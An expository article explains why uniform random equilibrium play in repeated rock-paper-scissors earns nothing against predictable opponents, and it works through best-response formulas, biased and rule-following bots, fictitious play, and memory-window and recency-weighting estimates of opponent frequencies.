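# Why equilibrium play is not the best reply to a predictable opponent in repeated rock-paper-scissors

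## The game, its equilibrium and the meaning of a fixed strategy

Rock-paper-scissors is a hand game in which two players each show one of three shapes at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. If both players show the same shape, they tie. People mostly play it to settle small matters, such as who takes out the garbage, for which it works about as well as a coin toss.

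Rock-paper-scissors becomes a game of prediction when played over many rounds against the same opponent. Few people choose without any pattern, and a player who spots the pattern can win more often than chance would allow. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, usually recommends ignoring such patterns and choosing rock, paper and scissors at random, with probability 1/3 each, in every round. On average, no opponent can beat a player who does this. But this player also gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock half the time, while a player who always chose paper would gain.

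In the usual scoring a win is worth +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The table gives the score of the player who chooses the row.

| | Opponent: rock | Opponent: paper | Opponent: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game because whatever one player gains, the other loses, so the two scores in each round add up to 0. In *John von Neumann's game-theoretic legacy*, Simonovits (2024) makes chess zero-sum too by subtracting half a point from each player's usual score of 1, 1/2 or 0.

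Every row of the table holds one win, one tie and one loss, so no move is inherently better than another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book founded game theory as a field, liked the game for this reason. *The Games of Matching Pennies and of Stone, Paper, Scissors* (Sakai, 2022) quotes a passage from the book in which they observed that all that counts is guessing the opponent's move correctly. They then asked how anyone could describe such guessing without first assuming something about the players' "intellect".

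### Strategies and expected payoffs

In a single round, a pure strategy is a move, such as rock. A mixed strategy gives each move a probability and leaves the choice to chance. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined it as a set of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, one for each pure strategy. One reason to randomise is that an opponent cannot foresee a move that the player has not yet drawn.

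With chance involved, a strategy no longer has a definite score against another, only an expected payoff: the average of the possible scores, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the opponent shows rock with probability r, paper with probability p and scissors with probability s. Rock wins against scissors and loses to paper, and the other two moves work the same way, so the expected payoffs are

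- rock: s − p
- paper: r − s
- scissors: p − r

A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities x, y and z has an expected payoff of x(s − p) + y(r − s) + z(p − r).

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. A mixture earns a weighted average of what its moves earn, so it can't earn more than the best of them, and at least one best response is always a single move. Nash used this fact for games in general, but it is easy to overlook. Quanta Magazine's *Why Winning in Rock-Paper-Scissors (and in Life) Isn't Everything* describes an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and suggests a mixture in reply that plays paper half the time. That mixture earns 1/16 of a point per round, which is more than the 0 from equilibrium play but less than the 1/4 from playing paper every round.

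### Why equal probabilities form the equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors. If one player always shows paper, the other does best with scissors, but then the first player should switch to rock, the second to paper, and so on without end.

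Rock-paper-scissors has an equilibrium once players can use mixed strategies. The central result of *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (von Neumann, 1928) is that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many pure strategies has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) gives a very short proof that extends this result to any finite number of players and to payoffs that need not add up to zero. Nash noted that, for two-player zero-sum games, the existence of an equilibrium is equivalent to von Neumann's theorem.

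The three expected payoffs above are enough to find the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors. If the opponent uses r = p = s = 1/3, all three are 0, so every mixture of moves also earns 0. Equal probabilities are therefore a best response to equal probabilities, as is every other strategy. The same holds with the players exchanged, so it is an equilibrium for both to use equal probabilities.

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose rock, paper and scissors with probability 1/3 each, independently in each round. If the opponent plays them with probabilities r, p and s, the player's expected payoffs from rock, paper and scissors are s − p, r − s and p − r, which always add up to 0. If the opponent's probabilities are unequal, these payoffs cannot all be 0, so at least one move earns more than 0. But in an equilibrium each player earns exactly 0, because either can secure 0 by choosing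 with equal probabilities and the two players' payoffs add up to 0. A move that earned more would give the player a reason to switch, so both must use equal probabilities. MathWorld's *Rock-Paper-Scissors* gives the same result, with 0 as the value of the game, meaning what each side earns on average when both play the equilibrium.

### Safe against everyone, best against few

Equilibrium play guarantees an average payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does. People often confuse this guarantee with the claim that equilibrium play is the best reply to every opponent, which is false.

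The guarantee follows from the calculation above, because a player with x = y = z = 1/3 earns a third of (s − p) + (r − s) + (p − r), which is 0 for any r, p and s. Von Neumann and Morgenstern built their theory around guarantees of this kind. In Sakai's account, they assumed a defensive player who rates each strategy by its security level, which is its lowest average payoff against any opponent, and picks the strategy with the highest level. Rock, paper and scissors each have a security level of −1, because each loses every round to an opponent who always shows the shape that beats it. Equal probabilities have a security level of 0, and no strategy has a higher one, because every strategy averages 0 against an opponent who uses equal probabilities. Sakai finds this "safety first" assumption debatable, and it is plainly debatable against a weak opponent.

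Equilibrium play is not the best reply to every opponent. Against one who always shows rock, it earns 0 on average, while paper wins every round. The misunderstanding probably comes from the word "optimal". Nash called each equilibrium strategy optimal against the strategies of the others, but he meant the others' equilibrium strategies, held fixed.

Poker can give the wrong impression of what equilibrium play achieves in rock-paper-scissors. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, point out that in complicated two-player zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy wins on average if the opponent makes mistakes, because many possible actions are bad against it. Rock-paper-scissors has no such actions. Every move has an expected payoff of exactly 0 against equilibrium play, so an opponent loses nothing on average, however badly they play. Brown and Sandholm note that equilibrium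 play in this game therefore guarantees that a player will neither lose nor win in expectation.

According to *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm*, many people believe that random play is always best, but this need not be true over repeated rounds with the same opponent. Billings (1999), in *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, barred purely random programs from a tournament and told would-be entrants that such programs would only have finished in the middle anyway. Equilibrium play is still not a mistake, because a player who knows nothing about the opponent has no better guarantee, and a player who departs from it takes on a risk, since the opponent can change strategy too.

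### Opponents who keep to one strategy

To do better than 0, a player has to assume something about the opponent, which is the difficulty von Neumann and Morgenstern had raised. The simplest useful assumption is that the opponent has a fixed strategy, a way of choosing moves that does not change over the rounds, though the moves may vary a great deal. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) provides good examples in its collection of 43 programs, or bots, from two tournaments held around 2000. The organisers had planted some deliberately weak bots among the entries.

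Some fixed strategies are just a set of probabilities. A biased opponent draws each move independently from the same unequal probabilities. The bot R226Bot, for instance, plays rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. Someone who knew these numbers would know that scissors was its most likely next move, but couldn't be certain of it.

Other fixed strategies follow a rule that bases the next move on earlier moves or results. RotateBot cycles through rock, paper and scissors in that order. CopyBot plays whatever would have beaten its opponent's previous move, so a player who has just played rock will face paper and can win with scissors. A rule can also involve chance. SwitchBot never repeats its last move and picks between the other two at random.

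A player can eventually work out R226Bot's strategy by counting its moves, but this doesn't work against RotateBot, which plays each shape in a third of the rounds, as equilibrium play does on average. RotateBot's pattern is entirely in the order of its moves.

Some rules are also very hard to see. PiBot takes its moves from the digits of pi, and to anyone who does not recognise the sequence it looks random. *rock paper scissors is not solved in practice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar trick for people, who find it difficult to be random by instinct: recite pi from memory, divide each digit by three, and let the remainder pick the move, with 0 for rock. (Four of the ten digits leave a remainder of 0, so a player who uses all ten will show rock about 40% of the time and has become a biased opponent without meaning to.)

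Real opponents seldom keep one strategy forever, but they may keep one for a while before switching to another. A block is a run of rounds in which the opponent's strategy stays the same. For example, an opponent might play three blocks of fifty rounds, favouring rock in the first, paper in the second and scissors in the third. In each block they play the favoured shape 60% of the time and split the remaining 40% evenly between the other two. Over all 150 rounds, each shape has an expected share of exactly one third, so a player who looked only at the totals would see no bias to exploit.

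### What repetition adds

None of this helps in a single round against a stranger, because the player has seen no moves and can only guess from general ideas about how people play. In repeated play, each round reveals one of the opponent's moves before the player chooses again. In the version that Lanctot and colleagues study, two players meet for 1,000 rounds and add up their scores. The rules and payoffs are the same in every round, and only the history of moves grows.

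A strategy for the repeated game can therefore be much more complex than three probabilities, because it assigns a set of probabilities to every history the player might remember. Each round has nine possible pairs of moves, so a player who remembers the last ten rounds could be in any of 9¹⁰ situations, about 3.5 billion, and could in principle act differently in each. Equilibrium play uses the same probabilities in all of them, so an opponent can learn nothing from it, but a player who sticks to it also learns nothing useful from the opponent, however long the match lasts.

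### Net score and win rate

Two measures describe the result of a match. The net score is the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the number of rounds. It runs from −1 to +1 and equals the average payoff per round. The win rate is the number of wins divided by the number of rounds, including ties.

Equilibrium play has an expected net score of 0 and an expected win rate of one third against any opponent. Whatever shape the opponent shows, one shape beats it, one ties it and one loses to it. The player picks each of these with probability 1/3, regardless of what the opponent does, and so on average wins, ties and loses a third of the rounds each. Sakai writes that the probability of winning tends to a half, but this holds only if ties are left out.

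These are averages, and actual results vary with luck. The net score per round of equilibrium play has a standard deviation of about 0.12 over 50 rounds, so a score of +0.1 or −0.1 means very little. Over 1,000 rounds, the standard deviation falls to about 0.03. When Lanctot and colleagues ran a uniformly random player against their 43 bots, it averaged 0.00 points per 1,000-round match. Its worst average against any single bot was a loss of 9.31 points, or less than 0.01 per round, which they attribute to noisy estimates and the way computers generate random numbers.

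Net score is a better guide than win rate to how well a player has replied to an opponent, because win rate treats a tie the same as a loss. An exercise in Quanta Magazine describes an opponent who plays rock half the time and paper half the time, and asks which strategy wins most in the long run. Paper and scissors each win half the rounds, as does any mixture of the two. But paper ties the other half, for a net score of 1/2, while scissors loses the other half, for a net score of 0, which is no better than equilibrium play.

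## What equilibrium play and a best response earn against a fixed strategy

Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with frequencies r, p and s, paper earns r − s per round on average, scissors p − r and rock s − p. The best move earns the largest of these three amounts, which is more than 0 unless all three frequencies are equal. Equilibrium play earns 0 on average whatever the frequencies are.

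### Two biased opponents

Suppose an opponent plays rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 net wins per round. Over 300 rounds, that is about 150 wins, 75 ties and 75 losses, or 75 net wins. Equilibrium play should finish roughly level. The standard deviation of either result is about 14 net wins, so a lead of 75 is far more than chance would normally produce.

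Paper earns much more against a stronger bias towards rock. Against an opponent who plays 80% rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors, it earns 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 per round, or 210 net wins in 300 rounds. In general, if an opponent plays one shape with frequency q and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the shape that beats the favourite earns (3q − 1)/2 per round.

At 60%, this formula gives 0.40 net wins per round. The opponent in the previous section had this bias, favouring rock, then paper, then scissors in three blocks of fifty rounds. A player who knew this in advance could play paper in the first block, scissors in the second and rock in the third, and average 20 net wins per block, or 60 in total. Playing any single move for all 150 rounds would average 0, because it gains 0.40 per round in one block, loses 0.40 in another and breaks even in the third.

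The gain from a best response grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the average result of equilibrium play stays at 0. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) describe the same contrast for symmetric zero-sum games in general, where both players have the same options and payoffs. They note that an equilibrium strategy that uses every move, as it does in rock-paper-scissors, never wins anything on average.

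### When beating the commonest move is a mistake

In both examples the best response was to beat the opponent's most common move, but this isn't always so. Against an opponent who plays rock 42% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 38%, paper earns only 0.42 − 0.38 = 0.04 per round, because it beats rock but loses to scissors. Rock earns 0.38 − 0.20 = 0.18, because it ties with rock, beats scissors and loses only to paper. Over 300 rounds, rock has an expected 54 net wins and paper has 12.

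The correct rule compares each frequency with one third. Paper does at least as well as scissors if r − s ≥ p − r, which simplifies to r ≥ 1/3 because the frequencies add up to 1. It does at least as well as rock if s ≤ 1/3. The conditions for the other two moves have the same form, so there are two cases:

- If the opponent plays only one shape more than a third of the time, play the shape that beats it.
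- If the opponent plays two shapes more than a third of the time, play whichever of those two beats the other.

Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, gives an example of the simpler case: an opponent who has played rock 25 times, paper 60 times and scissors 15 times in 100 rounds. Only paper is above a third, so scissors is the best response, and it earns 0.35 per round if those proportions are the true frequencies. The 42/20/38 opponent belongs to the other case because two of its moves are above a third.

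Two replies can be equally good when the opponent plays one move exactly one third of the time. In another Quanta Magazine exercise, the opponent plays rock 1/6 of the time, paper 1/3 and scissors 1/2. Rock, scissors and any mixture of the two all earn 1/6 per round against this opponent.

Choosing a best response can therefore require more than knowing how often the opponent plays their favourite shape. If someone plays rock half the time, paper earns between 0, if the other half is all scissors, and 0.50, if the other half is all paper. Playing the shape that beats the favourite is guaranteed to be a best response only when the favourite makes up at least two thirds of the opponent's moves, because no other shape can then exceed one third. Below that level, a player needs some idea of all three frequencies and usually has to estimate them from past moves.

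### Scoring a win as 3 and a loss as −1

*Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025) and *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) both analyse 300-round matches that award 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, paper earns an average of 3r − s per round, scissors 3p − r and rock 3s − p. These payoffs add up to 2(r + p + s) = 2. Equilibrium play chooses each move a third of the time, so it earns 2/3 of a point per round against any opponent.

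*Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2014) has a more general formula that gives the same answer. If a win scores a, a tie 1 and a loss 0, equilibrium play earns an average of (1 + a)/3. Setting a = 4 and subtracting 1 from every score gives the 3/0/−1 game, so the average there is 5/3 − 1 = 2/3.

Over 300 rounds, equilibrium play should therefore earn about 200 points. A player can earn that much without learning anything about the opponent, so the sensible benchmark in these experiments is 200 points rather than 0. Always playing paper would average 375 points against the 50/25/25 opponent and 690 against the 80/10/10 opponent.

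The new scoring can also change which move is best, because wins count for more. A player's points per round equal the net score plus twice the win rate. The table compares each move's average payoff under the two scorings.

| Opponent (rock/paper/scissors, %) | Rock, usual scoring | Paper, usual scoring | Scissors, usual scoring | Rock, 3/0/−1 | Paper, 3/0/−1 | Scissors, 3/0/−1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
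| 50/25/25 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 80/10/10 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.70 | 0.20 | 2.30 | −0.50 |
| 42/20/38 | 0.18 | 0.04 | −0.22 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| 50/15/35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.35 | 0.90 | 1.15 | −0.05 |

Against the opponent in the last row, rock is the best response under the usual scoring and paper is the best under 3/0/−1. Rock ties half its rounds against this opponent. Paper wins half and loses more often than rock, but it scores higher when a win adds three points and a loss subtracts one.

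Wang and colleagues note that these values do not change the Nash equilibrium. They are right, because every move earns an average of 2/3 of a point against an opponent who uses equal probabilities, so nobody gains by switching. But they also call rock-paper-scissors a zero-sum game, which is true of the usual scoring but not of theirs. In the 3/0/−1 game, the two players' scores add up to 2 when somebody wins and to 0 when they tie, so both players have an interest in avoiding ties. If they took turns winning, each would average 1 point per round, compared with 2/3 when both use equilibrium play.

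### Opponents who follow a rule

The formulas so far assume that the opponent's moves are independent of one another. If the moves follow a rule, their overall frequencies can be useless, as they are for RotateBot, which plays each move equally often by cycling through rock, paper and scissors (Ganzfried uses the same cycle as an example). Someone who only counted the moves might settle for equilibrium play, which earns 0 per round on average, but a player who noticed the order could reply with paper, then scissors, then rock, and win every round.

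The formulas still work if r, p and s are the probabilities of the opponent's next move given the preceding moves. After rock, the cycling opponent has r = 0, p = 1 and s = 0, so scissors earns 1. The best response is a rule for choosing each move based on the preceding ones, and no fixed set of frequencies earns as much. Always playing paper, for instance, wins one round, ties the next and loses the third, for an average of 0.

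Cross and colleagues describe computer opponents with four simple rules of this kind. The best reply to each is also simple.

| Opponent's usual next move | Best reply |
|---|---|
| The shape that beats the opponent's own last move | The shape that loses to the opponent's last move |
| The shape that loses to the opponent's own last move | The opponent's last move |
| The shape that beats the player's last move | The shape that loses to the player's own last move |
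| The player's last move | The shape that beats the player's own last move |

The opponent in the top row is the cycling one with some noise added, because these programs follow their rules only 90% of the time. If the other 10% is split evenly between the remaining two shapes, the best reply wins 90% of rounds and loses 5%, for a net score of 0.85. This is more than the best response earns against the 80/10/10 opponent, even though a count of the cycling opponent's moves would show no bias.

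Rules can also depend on who won the last round. One of the programs tends to repeat its move after a win, switch to the shape that beats its last move after a loss, and switch to the shape that loses to its last move after a tie. Although this rule has three cases, without the noise a player who kept winning would need to track only the one that follows a loss. The program would then cycle through rock, paper and scissors like the opponent in Ganzfried's example.

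Imitation can be exploited in the same way. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) studies a player who copies the opponent's last move if it did better than their own, and otherwise repeats their own last move. If the imitator starts with rock and loses to paper, they play paper next, and an opponent who knows the rule wins with scissors. The imitator then plays scissors and loses to rock, and the cycle repeats for as long as the game lasts.

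Imitation can be a reasonable rule in other games. Duersch and colleagues prove that in many of them, including several standard models of competition between firms, even an opponent who knows exactly what the imitator will do can't build up an unlimited lead. Such a lead is possible only if the game contains a structure like rock-paper-scissors, a set of moves in which every move loses to another move in the set.

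### Winning without seeing the score

Exploiting a rule can require little information. *Winning Without Observing Payoffs* (Blum and Dutz, 2024) considers a player who sees the opponent's moves but doesn't know the rules of the game and never learns who won a round. An earlier algorithm called Copycat allowed such a player to roughly break even in a symmetric zero-sum game. For any two moves A and B, Copycat keeps the number of rounds in which the player plays A against B close to the number in which they play B against A, so wins and losses nearly cancel.

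Blum and Dutz show that the player can win nearly every round if the opponent follows certain predictable strategies. Their result holds under these conditions:

- The game is symmetric and zero-sum, with payoffs of 1, 0 and −1.
- Every move beats at least one other move and loses to at least one other.
- The opponent knows the game and follows a deterministic strategy, meaning one that involves no chance.
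- The player knows which type of strategy the opponent uses, but not how the opponent chooses between equally good moves.

Rock-paper-scissors meets the conditions on the game. The simplest opponent that Blum and Dutz consider always plays whatever would have beaten the player's last move. A player who doesn't know the rules plays each of the three moves once, and each time the opponent's next move shows what beats it. After four rounds the player knows what beats every move and what the opponent will do next, and wins every round from the fifth on. A player who already knew the rules could start winning in the second round.

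Another opponent falls for the gambler's fallacy, the belief that an event becomes more likely because it hasn't happened for a while. This opponent plays to beat whichever move the player has used least. If the player stops using scissors, the opponent keeps playing rock, and the player can beat it with paper every time. With three moves, Blum and Dutz's method wins every round from the ninth onwards, and the first eight rounds include the time it takes to discover which move beats which.

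The analysis also covers opponents who keep their move after a win and switch to the next one in a fixed order after a loss. With three moves, the player wins all but at most 8 rounds of the match if the opponent also stays after a tie, and all but at most 13 if the opponent switches after a tie. A more sophisticated opponent plays the move that would have scored best against the player's entire history. Against this opponent, the number of rounds the player fails to win has no fixed limit, but it grows only with the logarithm of the match's length, so its share of all rounds shrinks towards 0.

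Predicting the opponent is the easier part of the problem. Blum and Dutz describe a general method in which the player lists every possible combination of strategy and game, predicts the move that most of them imply, and crosses out those that prove wrong. Each mistake removes at least half the list. A player who already knows the game only has to list strategies. If the list has 1,000 deterministic strategies and includes the true one, the player will make at most nine mistakes.

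Finding out which moves win is harder when the player can't see the results. Blum and Dutz construct a game with six moves in which a player is slightly wrong about the rules but predicts the opponent perfectly. The player expects to win every round but loses two thirds of them and ties the rest, and nothing the opponent does reveals the error.

For the same reason, their method fails against an opponent who always plays rock. This opponent is the easiest to beat in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, but their unchanging play gives no clue about which move beats rock. The player can also fail when they don't know the opponent's type. An opponent who always plays the best reply to the player's last move in rock-paper-scissors behaves exactly like one who always plays the worst reply in a version with wins and losses reversed. Any move that wins in one case loses in the other, so the player cannot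 guarantee an average above 0.

Blum and Dutz leave for future work opponents who choose partly by chance, and warn that winning even most rounds against them may be impossible. Against the 50/25/25 opponent, for example, even a player who knows the rules and all three frequencies can do no better than playing paper every time, which wins only half the rounds.

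## Estimating the opponent's move frequencies with limited memory

A player who estimates the opponent's move frequencies from past rounds has to choose how far back to look. A long record gives a steadier estimate, but part of it may date from before the opponent changed strategy.

### From observed moves to a reply

The simplest method uses every move so far. Before each round, the player

1. counts how often the opponent has shown rock, paper and scissors;
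2. divides each count by the number of rounds to get estimates of r, p and s;
3. uses these estimates to work out the expected payoff of each move;
4. plays the move with the highest result, choosing at random between equals.

If the opponent has played rock six times in ten rounds, and paper and scissors twice each, the estimated frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Paper has the highest estimated payoff, 0.4, so the player chooses paper, adds the opponent's new move to the count and repeats the calculation.

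Game theorists call this method fictitious play. George Brown described it in an unpublished report for the RAND Corporation in 1949 and in print in 1951 as a way to calculate the value of a zero-sum game. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's two players took turns updating their counts, whereas nearly all later authors have them update at the same time. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that both versions of the calculation work. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who both follow the method therefore end up showing each shape about a third of the time.

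According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), fictitious play is called fictitious because each player acts as if the others had a fixed strategy when they are in fact adapting. Against a biased opponent, the assumption is true. The same text gives the example of an opponent who has played rock 60% of the time, and recommends playing paper "more often". But the best response is to play paper every time, or rock every time if more than a third of the opponent's moves are scissors.

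Some versions start the count with a few imaginary moves, so that the first real move doesn't produce an estimate of 100%. Smyrnakis and Leslie (2011), in *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play*, allow any nonnegative starting counts. Equal starting counts don't change the reply in rock-paper-scissors, because a shape with more than a third of the real moves still has more than a third after the player adds one imaginary move of each kind.

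### Windows and recency weighting

A player can also apply the four steps to a memory window of only the last n moves, dropping the oldest move as each new one is added. In *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026) use a simpler rule to measure how strongly people respond to an opponent's recent moves. Under this rule, a player plays whatever beats the most common of the last M moves, or whichever tied move came last if there is a tie. They try every M from 1 to 10.

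Recency weighting lets old moves fade instead of dropping them all at once. After each round, the player updates the estimate for each shape:

new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest move

After each round, the player multiplies all three estimates by 1 − a, where a is a number between 0 and 1, and then adds a to the estimate for the shape the opponent just showed. Suppose a is 0.1 and the estimates for rock, paper and scissors are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. If the opponent now shows scissors, the estimates become 0.54, 0.18 and 0.28.

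Each update multiplies the weight of every older move by 1 − a. With a = 0.1, a move made ten rounds before the latest has about 35% of the latest move's weight, and the last ten moves together carry about 65% of the total. In this sense, recency weighting has a memory of roughly 1/a rounds, though older moves carry the rest of the weight.

The full count uses the same formula, but a shrinks with each move. As Berger notes, a player who has seen t moves gives the next one a weight of 1/(t + 1). The eleventh move counts for 1/11 of the estimate when it arrives and the hundred-and-first for 1/101, so the estimate becomes harder to shift as the match goes on.

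Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, cover all these cases by giving a move from u rounds before the latest a weight of γᵘ. If γ is 1, every move counts equally. If γ is 0, only the last move counts. Values in between give recency weighting, with γ equal to 1 − a. (People may not use any such average: in their experiment, players' stated expectations varied far more from round to round than a full count does.)

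### What a one-move memory earns

A player who remembers only the opponent's last move plays whatever beats it, and wins if the opponent repeats that move. If a biased opponent chooses rock, paper and scissors independently each round with probabilities r, p and s, the player wins with probability Q = r² + p² + s².

If the opponent doesn't repeat, the player is as likely to lose as to tie. After rock, for instance, the player shows paper, which loses to scissors and ties with paper. The losing sequences are rock then scissors, paper then rock, and scissors then paper, with a total probability of rs + pr + sp. The tying sequences are the same pairs in the opposite order, so they have the same total. Losses and ties therefore each have probability (1 − Q)/2, and the average net score is

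Q − (1 − Q)/2 = (3(r² + p² + s²) − 1)/2

Against the 50/25/25 opponent, the sum of squares is 0.375 and the player earns 0.0625 per round, out of a possible 0.25. Against the 80/10/10 opponent, the sum is 0.66 and the player earns 0.49, out of a possible 0.70. When the opponent favours one shape and splits the rest evenly, a player with a one-move memory earns the square of what the best response earns. The player therefore gets 25% of the available gain in the first case and 70% in the second.

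A player who remembers only the opponent's last move falls short of the best reply by switching moves unnecessarily. In *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry*, Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2025) analyse players who choose according to the opponent's last move. By their payoff formula, such a player earns no more against an opponent without memory than a fixed mixture with the same overall frequencies would. If the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and paper and scissors 10% each, a player who counters the last move plays paper 80% of the time and scissors and rock 10% each, but would earn more by always playing paper.

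The formula never gives a negative result, because the sum of squares is at least one third. So a player who knows only a biased opponent's last move can expect to do at least as well as with equilibrium play.

### What longer windows earn

The table gives the average net score per round for windows of different lengths, when the window is full and the player chooses at random among equally good replies.

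| Moves in window | 50/25/25 opponent | 60/20/20 opponent | 80/10/10 opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Best response | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Remembering three moves instead of one helps surprisingly little against the weakest bias. Against an opponent who plays 50/25/25, a player who remembers three moves chooses paper about 52% of the time and scissors about 20%. Paper gains 0.25 per round, scissors loses 0.25 and rock breaks even, so the player averages about 0.08 per round. The rule that Kim and colleagues use earns slightly more, about 0.086, because the most common move is the right one to beat here.

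Ten moves are practically enough against the strongest bias, but against the weakest they secure only 60% of the available gain.

### How many observations a reliable choice takes

We can also measure the difficulty by how many moves a player must observe to rank paper above rock with 95% reliability. Rock is the next-best move after paper in both main examples. As shown in the previous section, paper has the higher estimated payoff when scissors makes up less than a third of the observed moves.

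At 50/25/25, the true share of scissors is 0.25, which is only 0.083 below a third. The observed share varies around 0.25 with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75/n), or 0.433/√n, after n moves. In a normal distribution, 95% of results lie below the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, so the player needs

1.645 × 0.433/√n = 0.083

which gives n of about 73. At 80/10/10, the true share of scissors is 0.10, the gap is 0.233 and the standard deviation is 0.3/√n. The same calculation gives 4.5, or 5 moves in practice. The normal approximation is crude for so few moves. An exact calculation gives a reliability of about 92% after five moves and 97% after seven.

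The number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so small differences take many moves to detect. Against the 42/20/38 opponent from the previous section, rock is the best response, but the player can tell this only by seeing that scissors makes up more than a third of the moves. Because scissors' true share is only 38%, this takes about 290 moves, nearly all of a 300-round match.

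A player can try to exploit a biased opponent before identifying the best reply with 95% reliability. At 50/25/25, a player who mistakes rock for the best reply misses the 0.25 that paper would have earned but still breaks even. Only scissors loses on average, and the player can rule it out with 95% reliability after about 25 moves.

### When the opponent changes strategy

If the opponent never changes, there is no reason to forget anything. Changes between blocks are what make a limited memory useful.

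Suppose an opponent plays 80% rock for 40 rounds, then 80% scissors for another 40, and in each block splits the remaining 20% evenly between the other two moves. Playing paper earns an average of 0.70 per round in the first block but loses an average of 0.70 per round in the second, where rock is the best response. The calculation is easiest if the count of each move exactly equals its expected value.

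A player who counts every move starts the second block with 32 rocks, 4 papers and 4 scissors. Each new round adds, on average, 0.8 to the scissors count and 0.1 to each of the others. The player changes from paper to rock once scissors makes up more than a third of all moves. After k rounds of the new block, the scissors count is 4 + 0.8k and a third of the total is (40 + k)/3, which are equal at k = 20. The player therefore has a net loss of 14 over the first 20 rounds of the block and wins it back over the last 20, finishing the block with about 0 net wins out of a possible 28.

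A weaker bias would not change this delay if it were equally weak in both blocks. A player using a full count needs half as many rounds to adjust as the old block lasted, so after 200 rounds of mostly rock, the player would keep choosing paper for another 100.

Playing the move that beats the opponent's most common move does even worse here. Rock stays ahead of scissors in the full count until the end of the second block, when both reach 36. A player who follows this rule would choose paper throughout the block and finish it with 28 more losses than wins.

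A ten-move window starts the second block with 8 rocks, 1 paper and 1 scissors. Each new move replaces an old one, which raises the scissors count by 0.7 on average. After four rounds, the average count exceeds a third of the window and the player changes to rock. The player loses 2.8 net wins in those four rounds and gains 25.2 in the remaining 36, for a total of about 22. Chance variation in the window reduces this total by only about half a net win. Recency weighting with a = 0.1 also changes to rock after four rounds. A one-move memory adapts after a single round but often picks the wrong reply later, yet it still averages about 19 net wins in the block.

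### Sampling error against stale evidence

Forgetting old moves lowers a player's score when the opponent's bias is weak and lasts a long time. Over 300 rounds against an opponent whose move frequencies stay at 50/25/25, a player who counts every past move gets about 70 of the possible 75 net wins, while one who counts only the last ten moves gets about 45.

Mazzetto (2024), in *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions*, describes this trade-off for any set of probabilities that changes over time. An estimate from the last n moves has two sources of error. Sampling error comes from seeing too few moves and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many moves. Drift error comes from including moves that the opponent made under different probabilities, and it can only grow as n increases. The best n minimizes their sum.

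With blocks, the drift error is 0 while the window lies inside the current block. Once the window reaches into the previous block, Mazzetto's bound on the error jumps to the distance between the two blocks' strategies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. In the example above, this distance is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ideal window would therefore begin at the change, but the player doesn't know when the change happened.

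If the opponent's probabilities change gradually, by at most a fixed amount each round, the ideal window length is proportional to that amount raised to the power −2/3. For an opponent who drifts eight times as fast, the ideal window is a quarter as long.

Recency weighting handles the trade-off a little better than a window in the two-block example. With a = 0.1, its estimates are about as noisy as those from a nineteen-move window, but it takes four rounds to change from paper to rock instead of seven.

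Neither method includes a way to choose a or n. Smyrnakis and Leslie regard this as a serious limitation, because the right value depends on how the opponent will change. They instead adjust the rate of forgetting after every round, in whichever direction would have made the opponent's latest move seem more likely. This did as well as or better than a fixed rate in their tests. But the players in those tests were trying to reach a good joint result, such as assigning vehicles to targets, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would exploit an opponent.

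Mazzetto's method needs no advance knowledge of the changes. It tries windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 moves and so on, and stops when a longer window's estimate differs from a shorter one's by more than chance would explain. The theoretical guarantee is strong, but its safety margins are far too wide for a short match. In the two-block example, the method would never detect the change unless the blocks lasted thousands of rounds.

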